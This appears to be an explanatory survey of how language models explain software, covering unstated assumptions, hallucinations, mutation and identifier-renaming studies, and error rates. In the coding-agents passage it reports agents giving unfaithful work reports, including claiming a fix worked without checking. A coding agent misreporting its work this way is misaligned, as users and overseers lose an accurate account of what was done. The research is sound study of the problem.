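# Wrong and unstated assumptions in language models' explanations of software

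## What counts as an assumption in an explanation of software?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe in ordinary language what a piece of software does. Programmers use these descriptions when they take over old code or review a colleague's work, and people who cannot read code use them to find out what a program will do with their data. From here on, an explanation is any text in ordinary language about what a piece of software does or why. It contains behaviour claims, which are statements that someone could show to be true or false by running the software, such as "the form rejects dates in the future".

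Many claims about how software behaves rest on something the model never saw. Software engineers call this an assumption, which *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (2023) defines loosely as "a thing that is uncertain, but accepted as true". A narrower definition works better for explanations. An assumption is a proposition that an explanation depends on and that the material given to the model does not settle. So the same sentence can rest on an assumption for one user but not for another, depending on what each pasted in.

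### What the model gets to see

Source code is the text of a program as programmers wrote it. Programs consist of functions, named parts that each take some input and return some output. Functions often rely on other functions, whose code may be in other files. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) collected 2,055 functions from real Python and Java projects, and about 86% of them depended on code outside themselves. If someone pastes only one such function into a language model, the model is missing code that the function depends on.

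Even complete code leaves its author's expectations unclear. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that when a program checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reviewer cannot readily tell whether the developer expected the condition always to hold in the second place, expected it never to hold, thought it irrelevant or forgot to check. Readers guess at a program's purpose from its identifiers, the names a programmer gave to variables, functions and classes. Changing these names consistently would not affect how the program runs, but *When Names Disappear* (2025) treats them as anchors that tie code to human concepts.

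Sometimes the user supplies only a function's signature, which is its name and the types of its input and output. For example, the signature "get_age, takes a date, returns a number" doesn't specify what happens if the date is in the future, or whether the number can have decimals.

A specification describes what software should do. It doesn't establish whether the program complies, and it has gaps of its own. In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) define a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent software architect would need to assume or satisfy to implement it correctly, minus what the requirement states. One of their examples is "patient data", which they say implies compliance with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. They class this as a "domain" assumption, a category that covers unstated rules of a particular field, regulatory mandates and constraints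 on connecting with other systems. From here on, "domain assumption" has a broader meaning: any assumption about the subject the software deals with, including a guess about a date format, a unit or a valid range. Singh and colleagues distinguish hidden assumptions, which are absent from the text, from vague words like "quickly", which are present but imprecise. Their tool blurs this distinction slightly, because it first searches for ambiguous words and returns the requirement unchanged if it finds none. It would therefore miss a fact left out of a precisely worded sentence.

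Inputs and outputs alone leave the most room for assumptions. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) gives an example from programming by example, where a system has to find a program that fits a few samples. In this case, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 9, and 4 becomes 16. Squaring fits, but so does x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), which turns 5 into 31 instead of 25. Many programs can agree on the samples but differ on untested inputs. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, ranks this as the main obstacle in the field.

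A black-box explanation is one that a model writes from inputs, outputs and a description, without the source code. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, had GPT-4.1 write twenty of them, each capped at 150 characters, which leaves little space for caveats. For each, it received a signature, a one-sentence description and a boundary pair, which is two neighbouring inputs that a program treats differently. In one pair, an email checker accepted `a.b@example.com` and rejected `a..b@example.com`. GPT-4.1 attributed this to the consecutive dots and cited RFC 5322, an internet standard for email. That is a sensible guess, but two addresses cannot show that the program follows RFC 5322 rather than some home-made rule about punctuation. One of the software professionals who rated the explanations remarked that boundaries depend on an implementation they had not been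 shown.

### A definition, borrowed and adapted

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which presents a system that makes a model list the assumptions in the code it writes, gives a definition in three parts. A user sends a prompt and a model returns code. A proposition is an implicit assumption if:

1. the prompt does not state it,
2. the code behaves as if it held, and
3. at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

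"Meaningfully different" means that the two versions visibly behave differently on at least one input the prompt does not exclude. Wu illustrates this with a prompt that asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers. It stopped at the first pair it found, and if no pair existed, it returned an empty list instead of raising an error. The prompt had not asked for any of this. Wu also counts the choice of a fast search method over a slow one, but this fits the third condition less well, since both methods could return identical answers.

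Wu wrote the definition for generated code. The following adaptation to explanations is this text's own. A proposition is an assumption of an explanation if:

1. the material given to the model does not settle it,
2. at least one behaviour claim in the explanation depends on it, and
3. at least one alternative fits the same material but would make that claim false for some input.

"Settle" replaces "state" because code settles many things it doesn't state explicitly. For example, a careful reader can often work out from the code what a loop will return. A model that gets this wrong had the information it needed, so its error is a mistake rather than an assumption.

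The other difference is that the software already exists. If a model writing code decides to return positions, the code returns positions, even if the user wanted something else. A model that assumes somebody else's code returns positions can be wrong. Wu uses "implicit" to mean absent from the prompt, whereas an unstated assumption here is one that the explanation depends on but does not mention. If the model writes "assuming the dates are day-first", the explanation still depends on that assumption, but the assumption is now stated.

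### Phone numbers: an invented example

The following function, the explanation of it and the files around it are all invented. A web shop has three lines of code that check the length of a phone number:

```
def check_phone(number):
    digits = clean(number)
    return MIN_LEN <= len(digits) <= MAX_LEN
```

The function takes a phone number as text, passes it to another function named `clean`, counts the characters that come back, and answers yes if the count lies between two limits, both included. The code of `clean` and the values of the limits sit in files that the user did not paste. The model replies:

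> This function checks whether a phone number has a valid length. It accepts numbers of 7 to 15 digits and rejects all others, assuming that MIN_LEN is 7, MAX_LEN is 15 and the web form has already blocked letters.

A colleague then opens the settings file and the code of `clean`, but has no access to the form.

| What the explanation depends on | What the colleague finds | Case |
|---|---|---|
| MAX_LEN is 15 | The value is 15 | Stated and true |
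| MIN_LEN is 7 | The value is 2 | Stated and false |
| The form turns away letters | Nothing yet | Stated but unchecked |
| `clean` leaves only digits | It removes spaces and hyphens and keeps a plus sign | Unstated |

The form accepts 12345, although the false minimum in the explanation implies that it should not. This does little harm, since the reader knew which value to look up. The point about letters is already true or false, and "unchecked" only describes what people know about it. If the form accepts letters, it accepts `call-me-now` as a phone number, because nine characters remain after the hyphens are removed.

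The assumption about `clean` is the most troublesome. A 15-digit international number with a plus sign in front has 16 characters, so the function rejects it, and nothing in the explanation would lead a reader to check `clean` for the cause. The identifier `digits` makes the omission easier to miss. If this unstated assumption were true, it would do no harm until someone edited `clean`. A shop manager who trusted the explanation and told overseas customers to include the plus sign would be showing overreliance, the usual term for accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

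A model that gives 15 digits as the maximum length of a phone number probably gets the figure from telephony. KTH's *ITU-T E.164*, a Swedish university's course page on the international numbering standard, gives 15 digits as the recommended maximum, including a country code of one to three digits. Programs don't have to follow the standard. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for its widely used phone-number library puts the supported range at two to 17 digits, so a model that gave 15 as the library's maximum would be wrong even though the figure matches the standard. Programmers also make wrong assumptions about phone numbers. Google's *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Phone Numbers* starts with the belief that an individual has a phone number.

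### Slips, hallucinations and bugs

Suppose the user had also pasted the settings file, but the model mistook "at most 15" for "fewer than 15" and still wrote that the function rejects 15-digit numbers. This would be a reasoning error rather than an assumption, because the pasted material was enough to settle the question.

A hallucination is fluent model output that contradicts its source or has no support in it. Researchers who study text summaries label a claim "intrinsic" if the source contradicts it and "extrinsic" if nobody can verify it from the source, though it may still be true. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) applied both labels to summaries of code. *HalluLens* (2025) then redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are plainer terms and avoid this ambiguity.

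Unsupported claims can be hard to tell apart from contradicted ones, even in short code. Maharaj and colleagues describe a function named `getJobID` that only returns −1. A model summarized it as connecting to a database and trying to look up the job. They stress that nothing in the code supports the database, which makes the claim sound unsupported. But the code also contradicts the claim, because returning −1 is all the function does. "The shop runs this check at the till" would be a clearer example of an unsupported claim about `check_phone`.

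Both kinds are common among the errors in code summaries. Bae and colleagues had three annotators review 300 summaries by three models, including GPT-4. Of the inconsistencies they found, 35% misdescribed what the code does and 33% were content that could not be verified from the code. The second category also includes merely irrelevant material, so the share of unsupported claims is probably somewhat lower than 33%.

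Whether a claim is contradicted depends on what it is compared with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to name a reference and judge each claim true, false or unknown against it. "MAX_LEN is 15" is unknown against the three pasted lines and true against the settings file. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations. That seems too lenient for explanations of software, because an invented detail stated as fact misleads the reader even if the pasted lines don't contradict it. Stating the assumption fixes such a claim. The three lines don't support "accepts at most 15 characters after cleaning", but "accepts at most 15 characters after cleaning, if MAX_LEN is 15" follows from them.

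Slips and hallucinations can look alike to a reader, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of separating hallucinations from ordinary mistakes as an open problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes testing generated code by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what it rests on. A sorting program with one wrong limit passes this test, so its error is an ordinary one. A program that loads a package nobody ever published fails, because the package itself has to be removed. For explanations, the equivalent test would be whether rereading the same lines could correct the sentence. Rereading would correct "fewer than 15" to "at most 15", but it would not provide a correction for the sentence about the database.

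A bug is a fault in the program, and an explanation can describe it accurately. If the shop wanted to accept every international number, then leaving the plus sign in place is a bug, and "rejects 15-digit numbers that start with a plus sign" is a correct explanation of it. An explanation can also be wrong when the program has no bug. When Dasu and colleagues gave models requests that no code could satisfy, 43% of the resulting hallucinations were programs that could compile and run and were wrong only in what their comments or accompanying text claimed.

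### Intended and actual behaviour

Researchers can make a program's behaviour differ from its purpose with a mutation, a small deliberate change to the program's logic, made to see whether a test or a summary reflects it. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) remove, repeat or reorder statements, alter values, or swap arithmetic and logical operators. In one program, the function `get_min` returns the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element in front. They changed the function to return the last element, but GPT-4 summarised both versions as returning the smallest element in the heap.

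That summary is right about the specification, as far as one can be inferred from the name `get_min`, but wrong about the code. GPT-4 could see the changed line, which contradicts its claim, so it made no assumption by the definition above. A colleague asked what the function is for might well have given the same answer and been correct. When a user asks a model to "explain this function", it is unclear whether they want to know the function's purpose or what the code does.

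Programmers state expected behaviour with assertions, lines of code that fail when a stated condition does not hold. An assertion that `check_phone` accepts a plus sign followed by 15 digits would fail and expose the unstated assumption about `clean`. A passing assertion, however, does not show that the code does what it should. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counts a model-written assertion as correct if it runs without failure on the program under test, which is reasonable only if the program is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that a test built on wrong expectations passes on faulty code. An assertion that the altered `get_min` returns the last element of the heap would pass every time, but whether it should return that element has to be checked against the specification or with the person who wrote it.

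## How often do explanations misstate behaviour or leave assumptions out?

No study appears to have listed the assumptions in a sample of software explanations and checked each one. Researchers have measured related things, such as how professionals rate explanations, whether a summary changes when the code does, and how many statements in real coding sessions are accurate. Error rates run from about 1% to 15% for recent models and small pieces of code, and are several times higher for older models and larger programs. Omissions seem much more common than false statements, although the evidence for that is less direct.

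### Twenty explanations and 27 raters

In May 2025, Akbarova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the twenty black-box explanations mentioned earlier, five for each of four small functions. One function checks email addresses, one converts a number of bytes into kilobytes, megabytes and so on, one builds a calendar date from a year, month and day, and one calculates body mass index and assigns a weight category. ChatGPT helped suggest the input pairs for the email checker. For the other functions, the researchers took pairs from a search program that looks for neighbouring inputs with very different outputs. They told GPT-4.1 to avoid speculation and limited each explanation to 150 characters, or about 25 words.

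These explanations had no answer key, so the researchers surveyed 27 software professionals (14 practitioners and 13 researchers) with a median of ten years' experience. The participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each explanation was clear, correct, complete and useful. They were not told that a language model had written the explanations. The survey took 65 minutes on average, and six participants did not finish it.

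Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive (4 or 5), 19.5% were neutral and 17% were negative (1 or 2). Every function averaged between 3.5 and 4.0 on every criterion. Raters disagreed a good deal, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

The 17% pools all four criteria, so it includes people who found an explanation true but pointless, and it is not an error rate. The correctness ratings don't count errors either, because the survey defined a correct explanation as one that is factually accurate "given the assumptions". A rater who accepted a false assumption could follow that definition and still give full marks.

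The raters also could not read the code or run the program, and some made wrong assumptions of their own. Some objected that a year cannot be negative, but the function ran in Julia, a programming language whose dates allow negative years. Others found explanations less useful because the inputs were unrealistic, such as an adult 20 cm tall. Akbarova and colleagues suspect that some of the praise was for the tool that had found the boundaries rather than for the explanations.

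Six of the respondents, three from each group, then gave half-hour interviews. One said the explanations had helped with domain-specific errors that were not visible from the pair alone. This person also said that when a topic is unfamiliar, even a simple clarification can build confidence. That is a little worrying, since someone who doesn't know the subject would also find it hard to notice a wrong domain assumption. Another interviewee worried about looking only at what the explanation covers and no longer analysing the software independently. Survey respondents asked for definitions, references to standards and explicit assumptions. The researchers turned this feedback into seven requirements for explanation tools.

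When asked whether they would consider using a test tool with explanations like these, ten respondents said yes, two said no and the rest said maybe.

### The year that did not grow

Akbarova and colleagues found one clear hallucination among the twenty explanations. The date function had turned 5 August in the years 199 and 200 into `0199-08-05` and `0200-08-05`, so both outputs had four-digit years. GPT-4.1 wrote that the year field grows from 3 to 4 digits between them, "assuming all years are valid and zero-padded". Zero-padding means adding zeros in front of a number to reach a fixed length.

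| How the program writes years | Year 199 | Year 200 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero-padding | 0199 | 0200 | 4 and 4 |
| Without zero-padding | 199 | 200 | 3 and 3 |

The claim is false whether or not years are padded. It would hold only if the first year were counted without padding and the second with it. An unpadded year does grow from 3 to 4 digits, but that happens between 999 and 1000.

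The claim was therefore wrong even though its stated assumption was true. Both outputs given to the model show that the program pads its years, so by the earlier definition the padding hardly counts as an assumption. The model miscounted the digits, but the clause about padding made the claim look like a careful conditional statement. A reader who checked only whether the program pads its years would have found that it does, and might then have accepted the rest.

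There may also have been no boundary to explain, since both dates are valid and the function treats them the same way. The search program probably picked the pair because three of the four digits in the year change at once, but that happens whenever a counter rolls over. GPT-4.1 came up with a boundary because it had to explain one. A respondent made a related complaint about another pair, whose two outputs belonged to the same class of behaviour.

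The ratings for this explanation are the best evidence that the survey did not measure accuracy. Its median rating was 2 ("disagree") for usefulness but 3 (neutral) for correctness, so at least half of the raters gave it 3 or more for correctness even though it contradicted the outputs printed above it. Some raters noticed the error, and one wrote that the field has four digits in both cases.

Akbarova and colleagues found no comparable hallucination for the other functions. One in twenty explanations is 5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The count also includes only errors that a reader can see by comparing the function with its explanation. For example, it is still unknown whether the email checker follows RFC 5322.

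### Summaries of altered programs

Khatib and colleagues gave the models all of the code, so the models had what they needed to get the behaviour right. Their method has three steps:

1. They ask a model to explain a program in plain English.
2. They make one mutation to the program and, in a fresh session, ask for an explanation of the altered version.
3. A person compares the two summaries. If the reader can tell from them what changed in the code, the model passes. Otherwise it fails.

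They first applied this to twelve programs that GPT-4 had largely written, with 27 mutations each, or 324 in total. They then applied it to 50 human-written programs, with three mutations each, from *Less Basic Python Problems*, a set of exercises whose creators tried to keep it out of the models' training data. GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 each summarised all 150 of these altered versions, for a total of 624 evaluations on 62 programs.

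| Programs | Model | Mutations visible in the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A single function | GPT-4 | 76.5% |
| A single class (a bundle of data and functions) | GPT-4 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | GPT-4 | 28.4% |
| Several classes, with parts running at the same time | GPT-4 | 17.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-4 | 49.3% |
| The same human-written programs | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% |

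GPT-4 did much worse on more complex programs. It also did worse on longer ones. The programs it passed on had a median length of 60 lines, compared with 116 for those it failed on. Longer programs were probably also more complex, so it's hard to tell whether length or complexity mattered more. The mutation's position in the program made no significant difference.

The kind of mutation made no significant difference on the first twelve programs either, but on the human-written ones both models' summaries reflected changed values most often. GPT-4's summaries reflected 58% of changed values, 46% of removed, repeated or reordered statements, and 44% of swapped operators. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 92%, 76% and 88%. More than half of GPT-5.2's 22 failures involved removed, repeated or reordered statements.

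GPT-4 scored 76.5% on single functions in the first set but only 49.3% on human-written programs, even though these are mostly single functions too. GPT-4 had written much of the first set, and Khatib and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made those programs easier for it to summarise. The human-written exercises are also meant to be hard.

The researchers count false statements and omissions together as failures, so the 49.3% pass rate does not show how many summaries were false. In one failure, the researchers altered a sorting function so that it no longer sorted lists of two or more items. GPT-4 still wrote that the function checks whether the list has more than one item, which was now untrue. Another failure was an omission. A function stopped returning the value it had looked up, but neither summary mentioned the return value.

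The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers broke every program on purpose. Most code does roughly what its name and structure suggest, so a model that describes the usual behaviour will usually be right. A low score means the model's summaries are a poor way to discover that a program departs from it. Someone looking for a bug, or checking whether a shop's software follows the shop's rules, needs to find such departures.

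The test is lenient in other respects. The readers had two summaries to compare, while a normal user gets one, and a summary could pass without being entirely right. Khatib and colleagues report that both models often mentioned a mutation and then described the program as if it still worked as intended. However, GPT-5.2 called the altered code a bug, or used similar language, in more than 48% of the cases it passed.

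GPT-5.2's 85.3% is a best case, since the researchers did not test it on the programs with several classes. They expect it to do worse on those programs, though probably not as badly as GPT-4.

### Unaltered code and real work

Strong models make few errors when they explain short functions that nobody has tampered with. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an audit of 420 explanations of 30 functions, taken from ten categories of security weakness. Two reviewers rated an explanation "correct" only if it contained no material inaccuracy or unsupported claim. They passed 205 and 209 of GPT-5.4's 210 explanations, an error rate of 0.5% to 2.4%. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a much smaller model, they passed 122 and 138 of 210 explanations of the same functions, an error rate of 34% to 42%. The reviewers scored completeness separately, so a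 "correct" explanation could still leave out something important.

Older figures are much worse. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that one of the earliest evaluations found 67.2% of the code explanations by Codex, an early OpenAI model, to be correct. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex.

How often explanations are wrong depends on the task as well as the model. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that repair bugs automatically. Annotators compared each explanation with the developer's fix and judged 69.3% of them incorrect. Even for the best system, which ran on GPT-4o, 57.1% were incorrect. These are old models, but the task is also harder than describing a function, because an explanation of a bug has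 to identify why the program fails. If it gets the cause wrong, the explanation is wrong even if everything else in it is accurate.

*Between the Commits* (2026) examined real coding sessions, in which users ask about code they are working on and the model often has access to the whole project. AI had written all of the project's code. Two AI systems, Claude and Codex, scored the statements in the responses. They rated 91.1% and 89.5% of the explanations of how something works as accurate, so by their scoring about one in ten was wrong. This is probably the closest available figure to an error rate for explanations in everyday use, but it comes from a single project, and AI scorers may miss some of the same errors that an AI makes.

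Coding agents, which edit files and run commands, also report on what their changes do. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real conversations and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They excluded general explanations of how a tool works, so the figure mostly covers claims about finished work, but these often describe how the software behaves too. In one case, an agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still asked for 100 results. The agent's claim depended on the page using the default, and the agent had not checked that it did.

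To find out what kinds of errors occur, Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, including 25 that presented a possible cause as established and 17 that stated a wrong rule about how something behaves. For example, an agent said that a tool does not print its closing message during a trial run, and the user refuted this with a single trial run that printed the message.

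### Behaviour that summaries leave out

An explanation can be free of false statements and still not answer the user's question. Sam-Bodden (2026) tested this in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* with 15 classes from three Python projects. Each class had three questions about its behaviour, taken from the projects' own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 questions when given the source code, but only 4 when given a summary instead.

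The summaries could be up to 180 tokens long, or roughly 130 words. Summaries by Sonnet 4.6 led to 4 correct answers, as did summaries by a very small model. No summary led to a correct answer where the source code had not. Sam-Bodden concludes that the loss comes from summarising and not from the quality of the summariser. That seems right at this length, but the results don't show how much a longer explanation, or one written with the question in mind, would preserve.

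These omissions become a problem when readers fill them in with wrong assumptions, though they are not assumptions by the model. For example, someone who reads in a summary only that a function "validates the date" may assume that the program shows an error message for an invalid date, when it might replace that date with today's. A 150-character explanation like those of Akbarova and colleagues has far less room for such details.

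### Assumptions behind risk predictions

The clearest counts of unstated assumptions come from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), in which Zhang and Coston asked eleven models to write and explain data-analysis code for child welfare, healthcare and employment.

In the child-welfare setting, the user has records of calls to a hotline and wants to predict which children will be the subject of another call within six months. Staff would use the predictions to decide which calls to investigate. Families who were investigated also received help, such as counselling, which may have prevented another call. If the code trains a model on all the records, the model may rate a child as low-risk because similar children got help, but staff need to know the risk if they don't investigate.

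One solution is to learn only from the cases that nobody investigated. Let X be the recorded facts about a case, let T be 1 if staff investigated it and 0 if they did not, and let Y be the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the case would have had without an investigation. The solution works because

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

where E stands for the expected value and the bar means "given". The left side is what the staff want to know, and the right side is something the records can provide.

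The first equals sign requires conditional ignorability, meaning that among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to investigate is unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. This fails if, for example, a hotline worker investigated because the caller sounded frightened and nobody recorded that. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of not being investigated. Otherwise, some kinds of case would have no uninvestigated examples to learn from. The second equals sign holds if the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated case is its outcome without an investigation.

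In one of their seven prompts, Zhang and Coston told the model to learn only from uninvestigated cases and said why, but did not mention the assumptions that this approach depends on. Almost all the models followed the instruction. Among the six models tested in August 2026, only 2.4% of responses (13 of 534) named at least one of these assumptions. Among five newer models tested in late September, 21.1% did (95 of 450).

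The newer models differed greatly, and a model that did well in one setting could do badly in another. The table gives the number of responses, out of 30, that named an assumption.

| Model | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |

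Almost a third of all the responses that named an assumption came from Opus 5.5 in child welfare. Without Opus 5.5's child welfare responses, the rate at which the newer models named an assumption would fall from 21.1% to 15.7%.

The low rates also hold only for this prompt. In another prompt, the user explained how the staff would use the predictions and let the model choose the method. With that prompt, the five newer models named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child welfare responses that used a method the researchers could score. GPT-6 Sol did so in 23 of 29, compared with 0 of 30 when the user dictated the method. The models could name the assumptions but mostly did not when the method was chosen for them, even though a user who dictates a method without mentioning its assumptions may be the one who most needs to hear about them.

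The scoring was generous because a response had to state only one assumption, even if the method needed several, and did not have to consider whether that assumption was plausible. A vague mention of bias did not count. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and in a check of 105 responses by newer models, it agreed with one of the researchers on 98.

These findings all concern code that the models wrote themselves and statistical assumptions that textbooks discuss by name. An explanation of existing software usually depends on more ordinary facts, such as the value of a setting in another file. It is unclear whether models mention such facts more or less often than they mention statistical assumptions. In either case, a model's failure to mention an assumption is weak evidence that there is none.

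### The newest models

Zhang and Coston also checked whether each explanation accurately described the code that came with it. The AI judge found three inaccurate descriptions in 4,200 responses by the newer models, which is probably too few. In the separate check of 105 responses, a researcher found three inaccurate descriptions, and the judge had missed them all. This suggests a rate nearer 3%. At either rate, the newer models look more accurate than some earlier ones. With the prompt about how the staff would use the predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accurately described its child-welfare code in 13 of 30 responses, while each of the five newer models did so in all 30.

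There appears to be no general error rate yet for how models released in the second half of 2026 explain software they did not write. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026) comes fairly close. In this study, six models from six companies reviewed short programs, some of which contained a planted defect. When a model correctly rejected a program, its explanation identified the defect 99.5% of the time, according to an exploratory assessment by another model. That figure excludes correct programs that a model rejected, for which any explanation of the supposed fault is wrong by definition. Asking for an explanation and a fix led the models to reject about two more correct programs than asking for a verdict alone.

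### Why the figures do not add up to one rate

The studies' error rates are hard to compare, most simply because they count different things. In *Between the Commits*, about 6% of statements of checkable fact were wrong, but 22% to 23% of responses contained at least one error of some kind, because a response makes several statements. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) estimates that 9.6% of the steps in coding agents' reasoning are faulty claims, but that 97.8% of complete runs contain at least one.

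Counting errors per response also penalises models that say more, whereas a one-line explanation has few chances to be wrong because it leaves things out. In the same study, newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen solved more tasks than their predecessors but made 60% and 130% more faulty claims respectively. For DeepSeek, this was because the newer model made about twice as many claims in total.

The studies also measure different kinds of failure. Akbarova and colleagues recorded opinions, Khatib and colleagues counted false summaries together with vague ones, and Zhang and Coston counted responses that failed to name an assumption, even if the assumption was true. Averaging the 17% of ratings that were negative, the 50.7% of mutations that GPT-4 missed and the 78.9% of the newer models' responses that didn't name an assumption would give 49%, but that figure wouldn't be the rate of any one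 kind of failure.

To measure this properly, researchers would need to give models limited material about real programs, list every stated and unstated assumption in the resulting explanations, and check each one against the complete software. The result would still depend on which material the models were given. In the phone-number example, the model would not have needed three of its four assumptions if the prompt had included the settings file and the code of `clean`.

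## Why do models describe what names suggest instead of what code does?

A program carries meaning in two ways. Its structure, meaning the operations, their order and the conditions on them, determines what happens when someone runs it. Its identifiers tell human readers what the programmer had in mind. The two usually agree. *When Names Disappear* gives an example where they don't, a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers up. It could look like this:

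```
def compute_max(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = result + v
    return result
```

If a function's name suggests that it returns the largest number in a list, but its loop adds the numbers together, it returns 12 for the list 3, 5, 4 instead of 5. A model that writes "returns the largest value in the list" has followed the name instead of the loop. Testing the function on a list with only one number won't reveal the error, because the sum and the maximum are then the same.

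By the earlier definition, this is a mistake rather than an assumption, because the loop shows what the code does. If the user had pasted only the line `top = compute_max(scores)`, the same sentence would rest on an assumption, because the name would be the only evidence for it.

### Names are usually right

Language models learn by predicting text, and their training data includes a lot of public code with comments and documentation. Most functions in that code do roughly what their names indicate, so names are an easy way to predict what a function does, and they mislead mainly when the function is unusual. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose renaming experiments are described below, also expect models to use names and think this often helps, but they worry about what happens when the names are missing or wrong.

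*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of this shortcut. The researchers asked a model what a short program containing a function named `binomialCoefficient` would print. The function counts the ways to choose k things from n. The model recognised the name, used the fact that there are 3 ways to choose 2 things from 3, and answered 3. When the researchers scrambled the names and added some useless code, the model worked through the conditions and the loop one step at a time and again answered 3. Relying on the name takes less work, but it would give 3 even if a bug made the function return something else.

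A function's name seems to matter most. Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time and scored the models' summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a human-written description. The average score was 16.8 after they replaced the function name, 18.5 after a parameter and 19.0 after a local variable, even though the function name typically appears only once.

### Taking the names away

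*When Names Disappear* (October 2025) had four models summarize code with and without its original names. Some of the code came from ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and some from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems whose solutions mostly use names of one or two letters. GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

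| Model | ClassEval classes: original names | Renamed | Competition code: original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Summaries of the ClassEval classes got much worse. Summaries of competition code changed little; three models lost 3 to 6 points and the fourth gained slightly. Competition code had few informative names to remove, and its algorithms are often recognisable from their structure.

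GPT-4o was both a tested model and the judge, which makes comparisons between models less trustworthy. For example, GPT-4o's summaries of individual methods scored 65.9 with the original names, about ten points above those of the other three models. This could be because its summaries were better or because the judge was biased toward its own style. The falls in score are less affected, because each one compares a model with itself.

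A more serious limitation is that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is false. In one case, GPT-4o correctly described a class as a Minesweeper game. Without the original names, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned the game. That description could be entirely accurate, but it scored badly because it missed the purpose, which only the names had conveyed. So the ClassEval figures mainly show that models get a program's purpose from its names, as a human reader would.

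Predicting a program's output is a fairer test of whether a model follows the code, because the output does not depend on the names. In a first experiment, for which the researchers do not name a model, renaming reduced the share of correct first answers from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. They then compared four ways of renaming on the more complex programs in each set. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers for the 96 LiveCodeBench programs.

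| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Look-alike strings | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading names | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Misleading names lowered scores by at most 5.5 points here, while look-alike strings lowered them by 7.5 to 23.8. If models simply believed names, the misleading ones should have done the most damage. Much of the drop from look-alikes probably occurs because the variables are hard to tell apart, even for a careful human. On the 37 ClassEval programs, no single way of renaming was worst for every model. The prompt also told the models to simulate the program step by step, which leaves less room for guessing from names.

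Names can also lead a model to recall a particular program. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. GPT-4o did this for 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. In those cases the model was apparently remembering an answer rather than working one out.

### Giving code the wrong names

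A fall in accuracy can't distinguish a model that has lost a useful hint from one that has believed a false one. Shen and colleagues set out to separate the two in a study from September 2026. Their method, Face/Off, gives the same program four sets of names:

- the original ones,
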